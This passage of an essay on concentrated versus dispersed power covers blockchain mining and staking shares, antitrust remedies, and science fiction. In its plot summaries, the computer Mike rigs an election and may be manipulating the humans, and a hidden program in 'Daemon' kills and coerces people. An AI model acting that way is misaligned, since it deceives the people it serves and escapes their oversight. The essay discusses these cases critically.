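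Buterin fears that two checks on concentration are weakening. Automation lets an organisation grow without hiring, and so without the problems of managing a large staff. Products spread as fast as ever, but control over them spreads less, because companies can sell products that buyers can't inspect or alter. A farmer in 1950 could repair a tractor and a rival firm could copy its gearbox, but many new tractors need the maker's own software for some repairs. The example fits his claim, but he offers no measure of how control has changed over time, and free software has moved the other way. Anyone can now download an operating system that a company would have closely guarded in the 1970s.

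### How concentrated the networks are

The table gives the largest shares in three parts of the two biggest blockchains.

| Resource | Largest holders (per cent) | Fewest holders with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining pools, about early October 2026 | Foundry 26.6, AntPool 21.0, F2Pool 16.4, ViaBTC 9.8 | 3 |
| Staked ether, 30 June 2026 | Lido 21.2, Bitmine 11.5, Coinbase 10.9, Binance 7.9 | 4 |
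| Ethereum block building, one recent day | Titan 50.6, BuilderNet 29.9, Quasar 15.5 | 1 |

The mining figures come from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* and cover about a week of blocks. A pool is a group of miners who split their rewards, and its operator usually decides which payments go into their blocks. The HHI of the pools' shares is about 1,620, which American merger regulators would call moderately concentrated.

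The true figure may be higher. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025), lists ten smaller pools whose draft blocks are nearly identical to AntPool's, which suggests that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If those still listed in the October 2026 figures were still doing this, AntPool's real share was about 32 per cent. The HHI would then be about 2,150, which counts as high, and two operators together would have a majority.

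Rosenthal wrote in October 2024 that ten years of experience had proved his argument right, since five or fewer pools had always dominated Bitcoin. But the degree of concentration has varied. According to b10c, the six largest pools had less than 65 per cent of the computing power in May 2017 and 90 per cent in December 2023. The largest pool has also changed. Foundry mined its first blocks only at the end of 2020 and was the largest a year later.

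Pools are also weak evidence for his mechanism, which is about the cost of owning machines. A miner with a millionth of the network's power, mining alone, would find a block about once in 19 years, so she joins a pool for a steady income. But a pool with 5 per cent of the power finds about seven blocks a day. The computer scientist Ittay Eyal, whom Rosenthal quotes, says that miners have little financial reason to choose a very large pool and do so mostly because it is convenient and they trust it. Miners can also leave a pool within minutes. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly passed half of Bitcoin's computing power, and after many miners left, it promised to stay below 40 per cent.

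Block building on Ethereum is the clearest case of concentration. Proposers mostly leave it to whichever specialist builder bids the most. Ethereum's developers encouraged this because arranging transactions for profit takes skill, and they didn't want proposers to need that skill. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the arrangement spread profits among proposers but moved the concentration to builders. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20 per cent of the market, but by September 2024 Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7 per cent.

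Zhang and colleagues tracked builders' income from September 2023 to August 2025. They sorted transactions into 164,249 streams, each aimed at one program on Ethereum, and measured how far the split of each stream's payments among builders differed from the builders' market shares. Only 75 streams counted as exclusive, but they supplied 71 per cent of builders' income from trading. Traders whose profit depends on getting into the next block prefer builders that often win the auction, which lets those builders bid more and win more often. Small differences in bids matter because a builder that bids 0.001 ether too little earns nothing.

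The builders' market shares rose and fell with their exclusive income until October 2024. After that, the two leaders' shares no longer depended on it. Zhang and colleagues read the earlier correlation as a sign of cause and effect, but it can't show whether traders made the builders large or large builders attracted the traders. They conclude that the design made concentration inevitable.

The leading builders were less secure than that conclusion suggests. Beaverbuild moved its business into BuilderNet, a joint project with Flashbots and Nethermind that was meant to reduce concentration by using secure hardware to share transactions among builders. But according to Greenfield Capital, an investor with a declared stake in Titan's parent company, Beaverbuild's main suppliers mostly went to Titan instead. Rated's *PBS Landscape*, the source of the shares in the table, has a newcomer called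 Quasar in third place. The companies changed but the market stayed concentrated, as Shalizi predicts. Its HHI was about 3,700 on the day the table covers. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) reports 3,186 for earlier blocks. Greenfield Capital also reports that Titan builds about half of all blocks but keeps 80 to 85 per cent of the builders' surplus, as Rosenthal's third step would suggest.

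A majority of block building gives less power than a majority of mining. As with the sanctioned payments, Titan can delay a payment but can't keep it off the blockchain, and the average delay is about 12 seconds.

Older and simpler systems have concentrated too. Anyone can run a mail server, but most people leave it to a large provider, partly because those providers' spam filters treat mail from unknown servers as suspicious. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and a large part of the web runs on their computers.

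### Why Lido shrank

Lido was Rosenthal's best example from Ethereum. It takes deposits of ether, has professional operators stake them, and gives depositors a token called stETH that they can trade while their ether is locked up. The token is more useful when more places accept it, so the largest service should attract still more deposits. Rosenthal's 2024 post put Lido's share of staked ether at 31.7 per cent. Many people worried that it would pass a third, because Ethereum treats a block as final only after holders of two thirds of the stake have voted for it, so anyone with more than a third can delay finality.

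Instead, Lido's share fell to about 24 per cent when Buterin wrote *Balance of power* and to 21.2 per cent by the end of June 2026. In *Figment Outpaces Rivals in Ether Staking Growth, Lido's Decline Eases Dominance Concerns*, Darren Langley, who manages the rival service Rocket Pool, credits "a big community effort" to keep Lido below a third. Some people did choose smaller services on principle, but Lido's own token holders voted overwhelmingly in 2022 against limiting its size.

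Competition explains more of the fall. Services offering "restaking" let people use the same staked ether to back other projects for extra income, and their share of staked ether rose from 0.7 to 8 per cent during 2024, according to Unchained (2024). Lido's *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report* says that these services subsidised their customers heavily with their own tokens. Lido's co-founder Vasiliy Shapovalov told DL News that Lido had "failed to ride the wave" (*Lido eyes 'low-risk staking' to boost flagging market share*).

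Then large institutions began staking ether, and they cared more about legal compliance and control of their assets than about a tradable token. Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026) records that total staked ether grew by 19 per cent in the first half of 2026 and that Lido received less than 6 per cent of the increase. Over the same six months, the share staked by Bitmine, a company that exists mainly to hold ether, rose from about 1 per cent to 11.5 per cent.

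The research firm Four Pillars (2026) attributes the fall in Lido's share to faster growth in the market, not to ether leaving. This holds for the period since 2022 as a whole, in which the ether staked through Lido more than doubled, but not for 2025, when Lido's accounts show more ether leaving than arriving.

Lido's decline counts against the view that a leader with increasing returns must eventually take the whole market. Customers wanted different things, and a widely accepted token mattered little to a listed company. But stake as a whole dispersed less than Lido's decline suggests. At the end of 2025 the two largest holders, Lido and Coinbase, had 35.4 per cent between them, enough to hold up final decisions. Six months later the two largest, Lido and Bitmine, had 32.7 per cent, so they would have needed a third holder. However, Grayscale stakes another 3.1 per cent through Coinbase.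 If we count that as Coinbase's, Lido and Coinbase together have 35.2 per cent and can still hold up final decisions.

Will Shannon of Lido says the exchanges that gained on Lido are more worrying than Lido itself, because a few in-house operators run most of the exchanges' machines. He told Sandmark, in *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance had around 30 per cent of staked ether. In his own organisation's report, their share ten days later is about 22 per cent, or 25 per cent with Grayscale. Lido spreads its stake among some 700 operators, but 34 of them run about 88 per cent of it.

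### What the word "decentralised" hides

These arguments over how to count have legal consequences. In 2018 William Hinman, a senior official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said he didn't regard ether as a security, largely because Ethereum was decentralised. Securities law requires the people behind an investment to disclose what they know to buyers, and Hinman reasoned that a decentralised network has no such people.

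The legal scholar Angela Walch disputes this in *Deconstructing 'Decentralization'*, which Rosenthal quotes. She argues that the word is "a veil" over the actions of the few people who run the system. Anyone who believes that power is diffuse will conclude that nobody in particular does anything important, so there is nobody to hold responsible.

A few Bitcoin developers exercised the kind of power she means in September 2018, when they learned of a flaw that would have let a miner create coins from nothing. They announced only a less serious part of the problem, privately urged miners to install the fix, and disclosed the rest two days later. Secrecy was probably the right choice, since publishing the flaw would have invited an attack. But a handful of people made that choice for everyone who owned bitcoins, and the owners could not hold them accountable.

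Rosenthal goes further than Walch and calls the word "decentralised" a way for insiders to evade responsibility. Some insiders may use it that way, but others seem to honestly confuse architectural with political decentralisation, and a count of machines will mislead them as much as their audience. Walch's criticism is also limited because the developers could write the repair but couldn't install it on anyone's computer, so they influenced Bitcoin's users without quite dominating them in Pettit's sense.

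### Rules that penalise size

Some networks have rules meant to slow concentration. Ethereum takes part of a validator's stake if it signs two conflicting blocks, and the main part of the penalty depends on how many others are punished at about the same time. The proportion lost is roughly three times the share of all stake at fault. If a faulty program makes all of an operator's machines break the rule, an operator with 1 per cent of all stake loses about 3 per cent of its deposit, while one with 20 per cent loses about 60 per cent.

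This works even when an owner runs machines under false names, because machines with one owner tend to fail together. But an operator that never breaks the rule faces no penalty for being large, and careful professional operators seldom break it.

People who hold Lido's LDO token vote on how the service works, and for years those who only deposited ether had to accept the result. Under the "dual governance" system that began in July 2025, depositors can delay a decision by locking up their stETH, and the more they lock up, the longer the delay. Once they have locked up a tenth of all stETH, the decision can't take effect until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their ether. Buterin mentions this as a reason why Lido's share alarms people less than an ordinary company's would. The system protects depositors well, but it gives no say to other Ethereum users, who are also affected by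 Lido's size.

Stratum V2, a change to Bitcoin's software, could take power from pools without making them smaller. It lets individual miners choose which payments go into a block, while the pool only shares out the reward. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* (2026) reports that seven organisations, representing about 75 per cent of the computing power, joined the working group for it in May 2026. By the middle of the year, only two pools used it, and the table above suggests that they were small. Pools have little reason to hurry, since they would be giving up a power they lose nothing by keeping.

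### Connecting and copying without permission

Buterin places more hope in outsiders who force large systems open. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "adversarial interoperability" to mean making a product that works with another company's product against that company's wishes. In the early 1980s, Compaq and other firms worked out how the basic software of IBM's personal computer behaved and wrote their own version. Customers could then leave IBM and keep their programs. This counters the kind of concentration Shalizi describes, because a newcomer can reach the dominant network's users without first persuading them all to move.

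Competitors find it harder to connect to a dominant company's product when it is a service the company can change every day. In December 2023 a small company called Beeper released an app that let Android phones exchange messages through Apple's iMessage. Apple blocked it within days, and Beeper gave up after several repairs. Apple said it was protecting its users from fraud and spam, which is a real concern when unknown software connects to a private network. Blocking Beeper also preserved a reason for families to buy only iPhones. American law often favours the larger company, since breaking a digital lock can be illegal even when done to build a competing product.

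Copyleft uses the law to keep control dispersed. A copyleft licence lets anyone use, change and pass on a program, on condition that they pass on their changed version under the same terms. In 2003, after complaints that one of its routers contained copyleft code, Linksys published the router's source code. Volunteers turned it into OpenWrt, a system that now runs on hundreds of models from many makers. This diffused control in Buterin's sense, and under the licence a competitor couldn't make the code proprietary again.

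The most common copyleft licence requires a company to share its changes to a program only if it distributes the program, so a cloud company can run a changed version on its own machines and share nothing. Linux is under such a licence and no company can own it, yet it runs most of the computers in Amazon's data centres. A stricter licence also covers programs that people use over a network, but many large companies forbid their staff to use software that carries it. Copyleft spreads designs but does not reduce the cost of a data centre, so it works best where designs are the scarce resource.

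### The Bell decree and the Digital Markets Act

Governments can also order a company to share its patents. The best-studied example is a settlement of January 1956 between the US government and the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Bell from its equipment maker, Western Electric. Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries. It also had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, including patents on the transistor, to American companies without royalties.

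Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) using patent citations. A patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations are a rough record of who used an invention. The study compared Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age and technical field that had been cited about as often before the 1956 decree. If citations to both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference after 1956 is the effect of the decree. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

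The increase came from outside the telephone industry; Watzinger and colleagues found no such effect within it. Bell still owned the network and bought its equipment from itself, so a newcomer with a free licence for a better switch had no buyer for it. The decree is therefore good evidence both that forced sharing speeds up diffusion and that diffusion may leave a monopoly in place. Bell kept its telephone business until another antitrust case broke it up in 1984.

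The European Union's Digital Markets Act targets the markets that a monopoly already dominates. It applies to very large "gatekeepers", so far Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The first of them have had to follow most of its rules since March 2024. Apple has to allow other app stores on iPhones, phone makers have to offer a choice of browsers, and WhatsApp has to exchange messages with competitors that ask. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

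Results by the end of 2025 were modest. Mozilla said daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after the choice screens appeared, but from a very small share. Apple permitted other app stores but at first discouraged large developers from leaving its own by charging them 50 cents a year for each installation beyond the first million. WhatsApp opened to two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Signal and Threema, which might have drawn people away from WhatsApp, had refused to connect because they thought doing so would weaken their users' privacy. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million over its use of personal data.

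Unlike the Bell study, this evidence has no comparison group, so even the growth of Firefox may have had other causes. Two years is also a short time for habits to change. The WhatsApp case points to a more lasting difficulty, which is that the law can make a gatekeeper give competitors access, but they also have to want to use it.

### Who makes the powerful share?

The European Commission could act against Apple because the Commission is powerful, which is awkward for anyone who wants to limit power by spreading it. Many of the remedies need an authority that large companies can't ignore, and such an authority could use the same powers to punish its critics. Medieval Iceland had no such authority, and a few families came to control most of its chieftaincies. Robin Hanson openly accepted the problem when he gave antitrust to a government in his plan for private law.

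An enforcer may also be too weak or too friendly. In the Bell case, the Defense Department, which relied on Bell for weapons research, pressed the Justice Department to go easy on the company. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology firms. Premise 4 requires that holders of power don't collude and can't be coerced, and this must be true of regulators too.

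Pettit's account of domination suggests that an enforcer is less dangerous if it must follow published rules and defend each decision in court, because it then can't interfere at will. Automatic rules are safer than discretion in this respect, but easier for companies to design their way around. Buterin mostly proposes general rules. He mentions the European requirement that phones use the same charging socket, and suggests Harberger taxes on patents and copyrights and a separate tax that would fall to zero for companies that share their technology. None of these lets an official choose which company to break up, but officials would still have to decide how proprietary a product is, and companies would lobby them about it.

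A state can sometimes spread power by refusing to enforce a contract. Employers often make staff sign agreements not to work for a competitor, and these hold only if courts enforce them. California's courts have refused to since the nineteenth century, and engineers there carry ideas from one firm to the next. Michigan provides a test, because its legislature seems to have accidentally repealed its ban on such agreements in 1985. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with those in other states that didn't enforce the agreements, and found that Michigan's inventors changed employers about 8 per cent less often after the repeal.

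Patents, copyrights and the laws against breaking digital locks also depend on the state, so it could weaken them without creating a new authority. But these protections exist to reward companies for inventing things, and weakening them would reduce that reward. This method also works only against advantages created by law. The largest miners Rosenthal describes have cheap electricity and early deliveries of new machines, which courts cannot take away by declining to hear a case.

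## Dispersed power in science fiction

A novelist can invent a society, change one condition and work out what might follow, whereas nobody can rerun the history of medieval Iceland without the tithe. Philosophers do this on a smaller scale, as Nozick did with his imaginary warring protection agencies. Novels go into more detail, so they can reveal an argument's unstated assumptions. The drawback is that the author decides how everything turns out.

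### Revolutions that run on one machine

In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), three million people live in underground cities on the Moon in 2075. Most are discharged convicts, political exiles or their descendants. They have almost no laws and settle quarrels by custom. The Lunar Authority, which governs the colony on Earth's behalf, cares mainly about grain shipments. It runs most of the colony's machinery from a single computer, because one large machine was cheaper than several, though less safe.

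The computer has become conscious, and Mannie, the technician who services it, names it Mike and befriends it. Mike joins Mannie and two others in a plot against the Authority. The plotters recruit people into small cells so that a captured member can betray only a few others. But Mike is in touch with every cell, controls the telephones and keeps the records. He also plays the movement's leader, Adam Selene, whom nobody meets in person, and helps rig the election that puts the plotters in government.

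For a while, one machine, Mike, has more power over the Moon than the Authority's governor ever had. Premise 4 of the dispersal argument requires that people can resist or leave whoever holds power, and nobody on the Moon could have resisted Mike. Heinlein simply makes him loyal. The critic Algis Budrys suggested in 1966 that Mike might be manipulating the humans for his own benefit. The characters couldn't easily have found out, since much of what they know comes from him. The problem goes away only because a bombardment damages the computer and Mike never speaks again. The new government soon disappoints Mannie by behaving like any other.

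In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a program hidden on computers around the world carries out the plans of its single designer, a game developer called Matthew Sobol. It starts when it detects his obituary after he dies of cancer. It kills two programmers, infiltrates companies, and recruits people to a private network, the darknet, where they earn ranks and rate one another. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), many companies have given in to the program, and darknet members are building towns that produce much of their own food and energy.

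The program is decentralised in the architectural sense, since the police can't stop it by raiding an office or unplugging a few computers. Politically, it began with one man, who consulted nobody and chose the first victims himself. Pettit's definition requires someone who can interfere at will, which fits this case awkwardly because the man is dead and can't change his mind. But living high-ranking members control dangerous machines, and the people they threaten have no court to appeal to.

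Suarez assumes that Sobol could predict years in advance how people would react to his program. Real programmers have been worse at predicting this. The DAO, which was also meant to run without a manager, lasted less than two months.

### Control over knowledge

Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) tests premise 1, that domination rests on control of a resource people can't do without. About 170 years before the story, anarchists from the planet Urras settled its barren moon, Anarres. They have no money, property, written laws or prisons. An office with a computer matches people to work, and anyone may refuse a posting. If owning things were the only source of domination, Anarres would have none.

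In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, the physicist Shevek discovers that some people still hold power over others in an anarchist society without private property. Sabul, a senior colleague, can't give him orders but in effect decides which physics manuscripts get printed. He insists on appearing as co-author of Shevek's work and later obstructs it. Sabul controls access to readers, which the society's founders didn't think of as property.

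Public opinion has power too. Shevek explains on Urras that neighbours mock or beat up people who refuse to work, and that a small community may take a man's name off the list for meals, so that he has to cook and eat alone. Eventually he moves somewhere else. Shevek's friend Tirin, who wrote a play that people disliked, gets one menial posting after another and ends up in an asylum. The neighbours on Anarres know they can count on one another's support, so by Pettit's test they dominate anyone they turn against.

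Jo Freeman described something similar at about the same time in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay on women's groups that had rejected formal leaders. Networks of friends made the decisions, and because these networks officially had no power, other members found them hard to challenge.

In *The Dispossessed*, Le Guin's remedy for Sabul's control over publication is to spread the power to publish. Anyone on Anarres may form an association, so Shevek and his friends start one and print his work themselves. The association is less help against public opinion, and an angry crowd nearly kills Shevek when he leaves for Urras. There he realises that his hosts want to exploit his new theory, so he has it sent to every known world to prevent any government from keeping it for itself.

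In Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, the governments of Urras gave the anarchists a world of their own, Anarres, and promised not to interfere. They keep that promise as long as Anarres supplies them with metals. This arrangement makes things easier for the anarchists, so Le Guin shows a good deal about how power grows inside a society without rulers but little about whether such a society could survive a hostile neighbour.

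In Vernor Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the scarce resource is expertise. The Qeng Ho are interstellar traders whose ships travel slower than light, so no capital could govern them all. Their rivals, the Emergents, use a virus to induce a state called Focus, in which people become obsessed with one speciality and work on it for their masters. Tomas Nau, who leads an Emergent fleet, ambushes a Qeng Ho fleet and enslaves many of the captured experts this way.

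Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers were protected by knowing things their headquarters didn't. Focus removes that protection. The expert still has the knowledge but no longer wants to withhold it, so Nau can use thousands of specialised skills without bargaining. The protection therefore depends on experts being able to refuse, or at least to work badly on purpose.

Vinge also had to assume that computers stop improving, since nobody would enslave translators and programmers if machines could do their work. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the novel, explains that Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive soon and had to invent reasons for its absence to write about recognisable people. Vinge told Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, that if hardware stopped improving, stable utopias would probably be hard to maintain where people had nowhere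 to move. His traders outlast the planetary civilisations they trade with because they can fly away when one collapses.

### Weapons in many hands

Premise 5, that spreading a resource does less harm than concentrating it, is hardest to believe when the resource is a weapon. In Vinge's *The Peace War* (1984), a government laboratory in California invents a machine that can enclose anything in an impenetrable sphere called a bobble. The laboratory's managers enclose the world's military bases and some whole cities, call themselves the Peace Authority, and ban most technical progress so that nobody can compete with them. The Alexandrian points out that Vinge gives the Authority's members different motives and goals instead of making them simply a gang of villains.

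The ban leads to the Authority's defeat. For about fifty years, the Authority fails to learn that time stops inside a bobble and that bobbles eventually burst. People called Tinkers secretly develop small electronics far better than anything the Authority allows. One of the bobble's original inventors, helped by a gifted boy, builds a generator that needs little power and can make bobbles of any size. Because the Authority's machines are huge, the rebels can defeat it by enclosing its power plants.

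Dispersal is possible here because Vinge decided that a version of the weapon could run on little energy. If every bobble had needed a power station, the Tinkers would have had to capture one, as Heinlein's rebels capture the computer. People inside a bobble also survive, though they lose decades, so Vinge could give the weapon to many characters without much bloodshed.

His sequel, *The Ungoverned* (1985), involves more dangerous weapons. The Republic of New Mexico invades Kansas, where customers sign up with protection companies of the kind David Friedman proposed. According to TV Tropes' *The Ungoverned*, each customer also accepts the code of a private legal system, such as Midwest Jurisprudence, and the companies regard a government at war as another criminal gang.

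Econlib notes that Friedman himself, in a chapter called "National Defense: The Hard Problem", admitted that anarchists lacked a good solution to national defence. An army protects everyone in an area, including people who haven't paid, so each customer would rather let others pay. In one of Vinge's two answers, his hero, Wil Brierson, works for a company that may have to compensate its customers for damage. Grossberg, in *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society*, argues that this gives the company a financial reason to keep the destruction small. The incentive follows from how the companies work, though it wouldn't by itself pay for an army.

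The other answer is a farmer called Jake Schwartz, who has spent three years stockpiling military weapons, including nuclear ones. The invaders don't expect a single farm to be so dangerous. Nobody else has to pay for this defence, because Schwartz bought the weapons himself out of fear. But the nuclear weapons were illegal even in Kansas, so the companies had evidently failed to protect his neighbours from him. The neighbours were lucky that the invasion came before any dispute with him.

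Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995) contains the most direct debate about premise 5. Machines in every home and street assemble food and goods from molecules that arrive through a network of pipes called the Feed. Rich societies such as New Atlantis supply the Feed, and people who depend on it can lose everything if someone cuts the line. A secretive network called CryptNet and a powerful Chinese figure called Dr. X want to replace the Feed with the Seed, which would grow into whatever its owner wanted without a supply line.

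An officer of New Atlantis argues that if everyone had a Seed, anyone could make weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs. Dr. X answers that the Feed is a foreign system that keeps China dependent. Both arguments have merit, and Stephenson doesn't settle the question. At the end, his heroine, Nell, interrupts a ritual that would have helped complete the Seed, but she does so to save the woman who taught her. Stephenson also leaves out compromises, such as a Seed that could grow food and houses but not explosives, so the choice looks starker than it might be.

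### Heroes and bystanders

The table compares who makes liberation possible in each story and who pays for the weapons.

| Story | Whom liberation depends on | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | A conscious computer | Moon residents, who lose three times as many people as the invaders, and spectators on Earth |
| *The Dispossessed* | A physicist of genius | Protesters on Urras, whom the state attacks |
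| *The Peace War* | An inventor and a gifted boy | People in bobbles, who lose years |
| *The Ungoverned* | A heavily armed farmer and an insurance agent | The invaders, and neighbours who live beside nuclear weapons |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | A legendary trader in disguise | Experts enslaved by the virus |
| *The Diamond Age* | A girl with an extraordinary book | Poor districts, and residents of Shanghai during a revolt |
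| *Daemon* and *Freedom™* | A dead programmer | Anyone the program or its members attack |

Each of these stories needs someone exceptional, partly because novels usually follow a few people closely. This is a problem for anyone who uses the books to support the dispersal argument, in which twenty separately owned wells are supposed to protect the valley even if every owner is selfish and ordinary. In most of these plots, one concentration of power defeats another, and the victims are safe only because the winner is kind or loses interest.

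In *A Deepness in the Sky*, Nau watches his captives through tiny networked sensors that the Qeng Ho invented. One captive, Pham Nuwen, is living under a false name and knows a secret way to control the sensors. He once tried and failed to unite the traders in an interstellar empire, and Focus tempts him because its slaves could make the empire work. The other captives' freedom therefore depends on whether he resists the temptation, which he does, although they have no way to make him.

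Le Guin's plot relies least on its hero. Shevek's physics takes genius, but anyone else on Anarres could start a printing association, as he does.

The people harmed by the weapons seldom agreed to the risk. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the rebels throw rocks at thinly populated parts of Earth and announce the times and places in advance, but sightseers and religious groups go there anyway and die. The rebels did give a warning, but they also chose a weapon as powerful as an atomic bomb and relied on their aim. In *The Diamond Age*, clouds of microscopic machines fight in the air around New Atlantis. People in the poor districts nearby, including Nell's brother, own none of the machines on either side, but dust from the destroyed ones damages their lungs.

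### What readers took from the stories

Some of these writers had a documented influence on people who built or defended decentralised systems. David Friedman dedicated *The Machinery of Freedom* to Heinlein, Hayek and his father, as people he had learned from. Loyd Blankenship, who wrote the 1986 essay known as *The Hacker Manifesto*, said the idea of revolution in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* had inspired him.

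In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), hackers who call themselves warlocks meet in a virtual world and hide their legal names, because anyone who learns a warlock's name can control him. Government agents learn the name of one, Mr. Slippery, and force him to help them catch a mysterious newcomer, the Mailman, who turns out to be a runaway AI program from a military project. To beat it, Mr. Slippery and his friend Erythrina merge their minds with the world's computer systems. They then give up this power, so nobody has to take it from them, much as the powerful computer Mike conveniently falls silent at the end of Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*.

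Timothy May read the novella in 1986. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, quotes May's later account of how it fitted with David Chaum's work on untraceable payments and how these ideas led May to write his manifesto in 1988. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May borrowed Vinge's term when he predicted that people would trade without knowing each other's "True Name, or legal identity". In *Vinge's True Email name ?* (1995), a message to the cypherpunks' mailing list, he wrote of the "explicit role" the story had played in the group's early motivation, and added that Vinge knew about this and was generally pleased. In another message that month, *True Names* (1995), May said he thought of encryption as putting data inside a bobble.

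These statements show that the story gave May a goal and some vocabulary. The methods came from elsewhere, since Chaum had worked out blind signatures independently of Vinge. May also lists Orson Scott Card, John Brunner and Neal Stephenson as influences, so the whole movement can't be traced to one novella.

Abbate thinks May misread *True Names*. He called its politics anarcho-capitalist, but the warlocks show little respect for private property, and she sees their society as closer to technocracy because people with skill and hardware have power over everyone else. Her reading fits the plot better. The story was also a warning about coercion. Agents could force Mr. Slippery to work for them once they knew who he was, however powerful his programs were, much as prosecutors could charge the developers of Tornado Cash.

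The story inspired an attack on state power, but other readers took something less political from it. Chip Morningstar and Randall Farmer used it as a model for Habitat, an early online game that Lucasfilm created in 1985, and put Vinge's face on the game's money. A company ran this virtual world on its own computers. Mark Pesce, who helped create a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, said he was among those who had devoted their careers to realising Vinge's vision.

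### What an invented case can show

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, complained that people often began discussions of the subject with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films were past cases to learn from. An author chooses one outcome because it makes a good story and then fills in the details, so the reader learns nothing about how likely that outcome is.

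When the plotters in Heinlein's novel ask Mike about their chances, he gives them one in seven. If he is right, we should expect six failed revolutions for each success, but Heinlein wrote only about a success. Detailed plots mislead readers further about the odds. If a revolt needs five separate strokes of luck, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Yet a reader who has watched each of them happen may find the ending almost inevitable.

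A single fictional case can still refute a claim that something must always be true. People who say that nobody can dominate anyone without owning something have to explain what Sabul does to Shevek in *The Dispossessed*. They could reasonably answer that access to a printing press is a kind of property, but that changes premise 1, and they should then look for other gatekeepers too. *Daemon* is a similar counterexample to the belief that a system without a central computer has no central author. Neither novel shows how common such cases are, which requires evidence from real organisations and networks.

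Authors' politics also affect which fictional societies succeed. Vinge told Reason in 2007 that people are "more diverse and distributed and resourceful and even coordinated than any government" (quoted in Reason's *Inside Vernor Vinge's FBI File*, 2025). At the end of *The Peace War*, Allison Parker, an Air Force officer, criticises life without government, which disappointed some libertarian readers. Vinge (1987) replied that her views were those of a twentieth-century liberal, and that he had wanted to "spell out the arguments…and then step on them". In *The Ungoverned*, Kansas defeats New Mexico, as his politics would suggest. Grossberg praises the novella as a plausible picture of a libertarian society, but he founded the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave it an award. He also says that its society roughly follows the ideas of Friedman and similar thinkers, so that society's success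 in the story can't count as independent support for them.

Le Guin also had political sympathies. She read the anarchists Peter Kropotkin and Paul Goodman while preparing *The Dispossessed*, felt an immediate affinity with them, and set out to write an anarchist utopia because she thought nobody had yet written one. Yet she included Sabul, the crowd at the spaceport and Tirin's asylum. A sympathetic author has little reason to invent such failures unless she thinks they are likely, so her account of how Anarres goes wrong deserves more weight than Vinge's account of how Kansas wins.

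## Markets among computer programs and AI agents

Some engineers have proposed a world in which many programs each own a little computing power and trade it. This is the reverse of Heinlein's Mike and the program in *Daemon*, which are single pieces of software that gain power over whole societies. The proposal is decades older than today's AI, and some researchers now hope a version of it could keep AI systems in check.

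### Programs with property

In 1988 the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler published three papers on what they called agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Miller later co-founded a blockchain company, Agoric, which keeps the papers online. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) starts with a problem in growing programs, which would break when one part changed data that another part relied on. Programmers responded by giving each part sole control of its own data, so that other parts had to send requests to that part instead of changing the data directly. Miller and Drexler call this a reinvention of property rights. The operating system still decided how much memory and processor time each program got, and they wanted programs to buy these instead.

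In their market, the owner of a machine charges programs for using it. Each program passes the cost on to whoever uses it, and may add a royalty for its author. A spell-checker might pay for a hundredth of a second of processing and charge the word processor slightly more. Programs can then use prices to judge what memory and time are worth elsewhere, much as Hayek's canning company did with tin.

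Programs in this market can't rob or threaten one another, because a security rule limits what they can reach. Program A can gain access to program B in only three ways:

- A's creator already has access to B and builds it into A.
- Another program that has access to B passes it to A in a message.
- A creates B.

A newly installed game therefore can't read your address book, or even send it a request, unless another program gives it access. A computer can make theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. Nozick's reason for expecting protection agencies to merge seems not to apply here, because no program can use force against another.

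However, the protection comes from the software layer that enforces the rule, not from trade. Miller and Drexler point out that a program running beneath that layer can ignore it and "wreak havoc" on the programs above. Whoever controls the layer, usually the machine's owner or the maker of its operating system, can interfere with every program above it at will.

The plan would also have taken some control away from users. Authors could charge for each use of a program only if customers couldn't copy it, so Miller and Drexler suggested running programs on guarded remote machines, or in sealed boxes that would erase their secrets if anyone opened them. Users couldn't have opened such a box and changed what it did, as they could with an Apple II.

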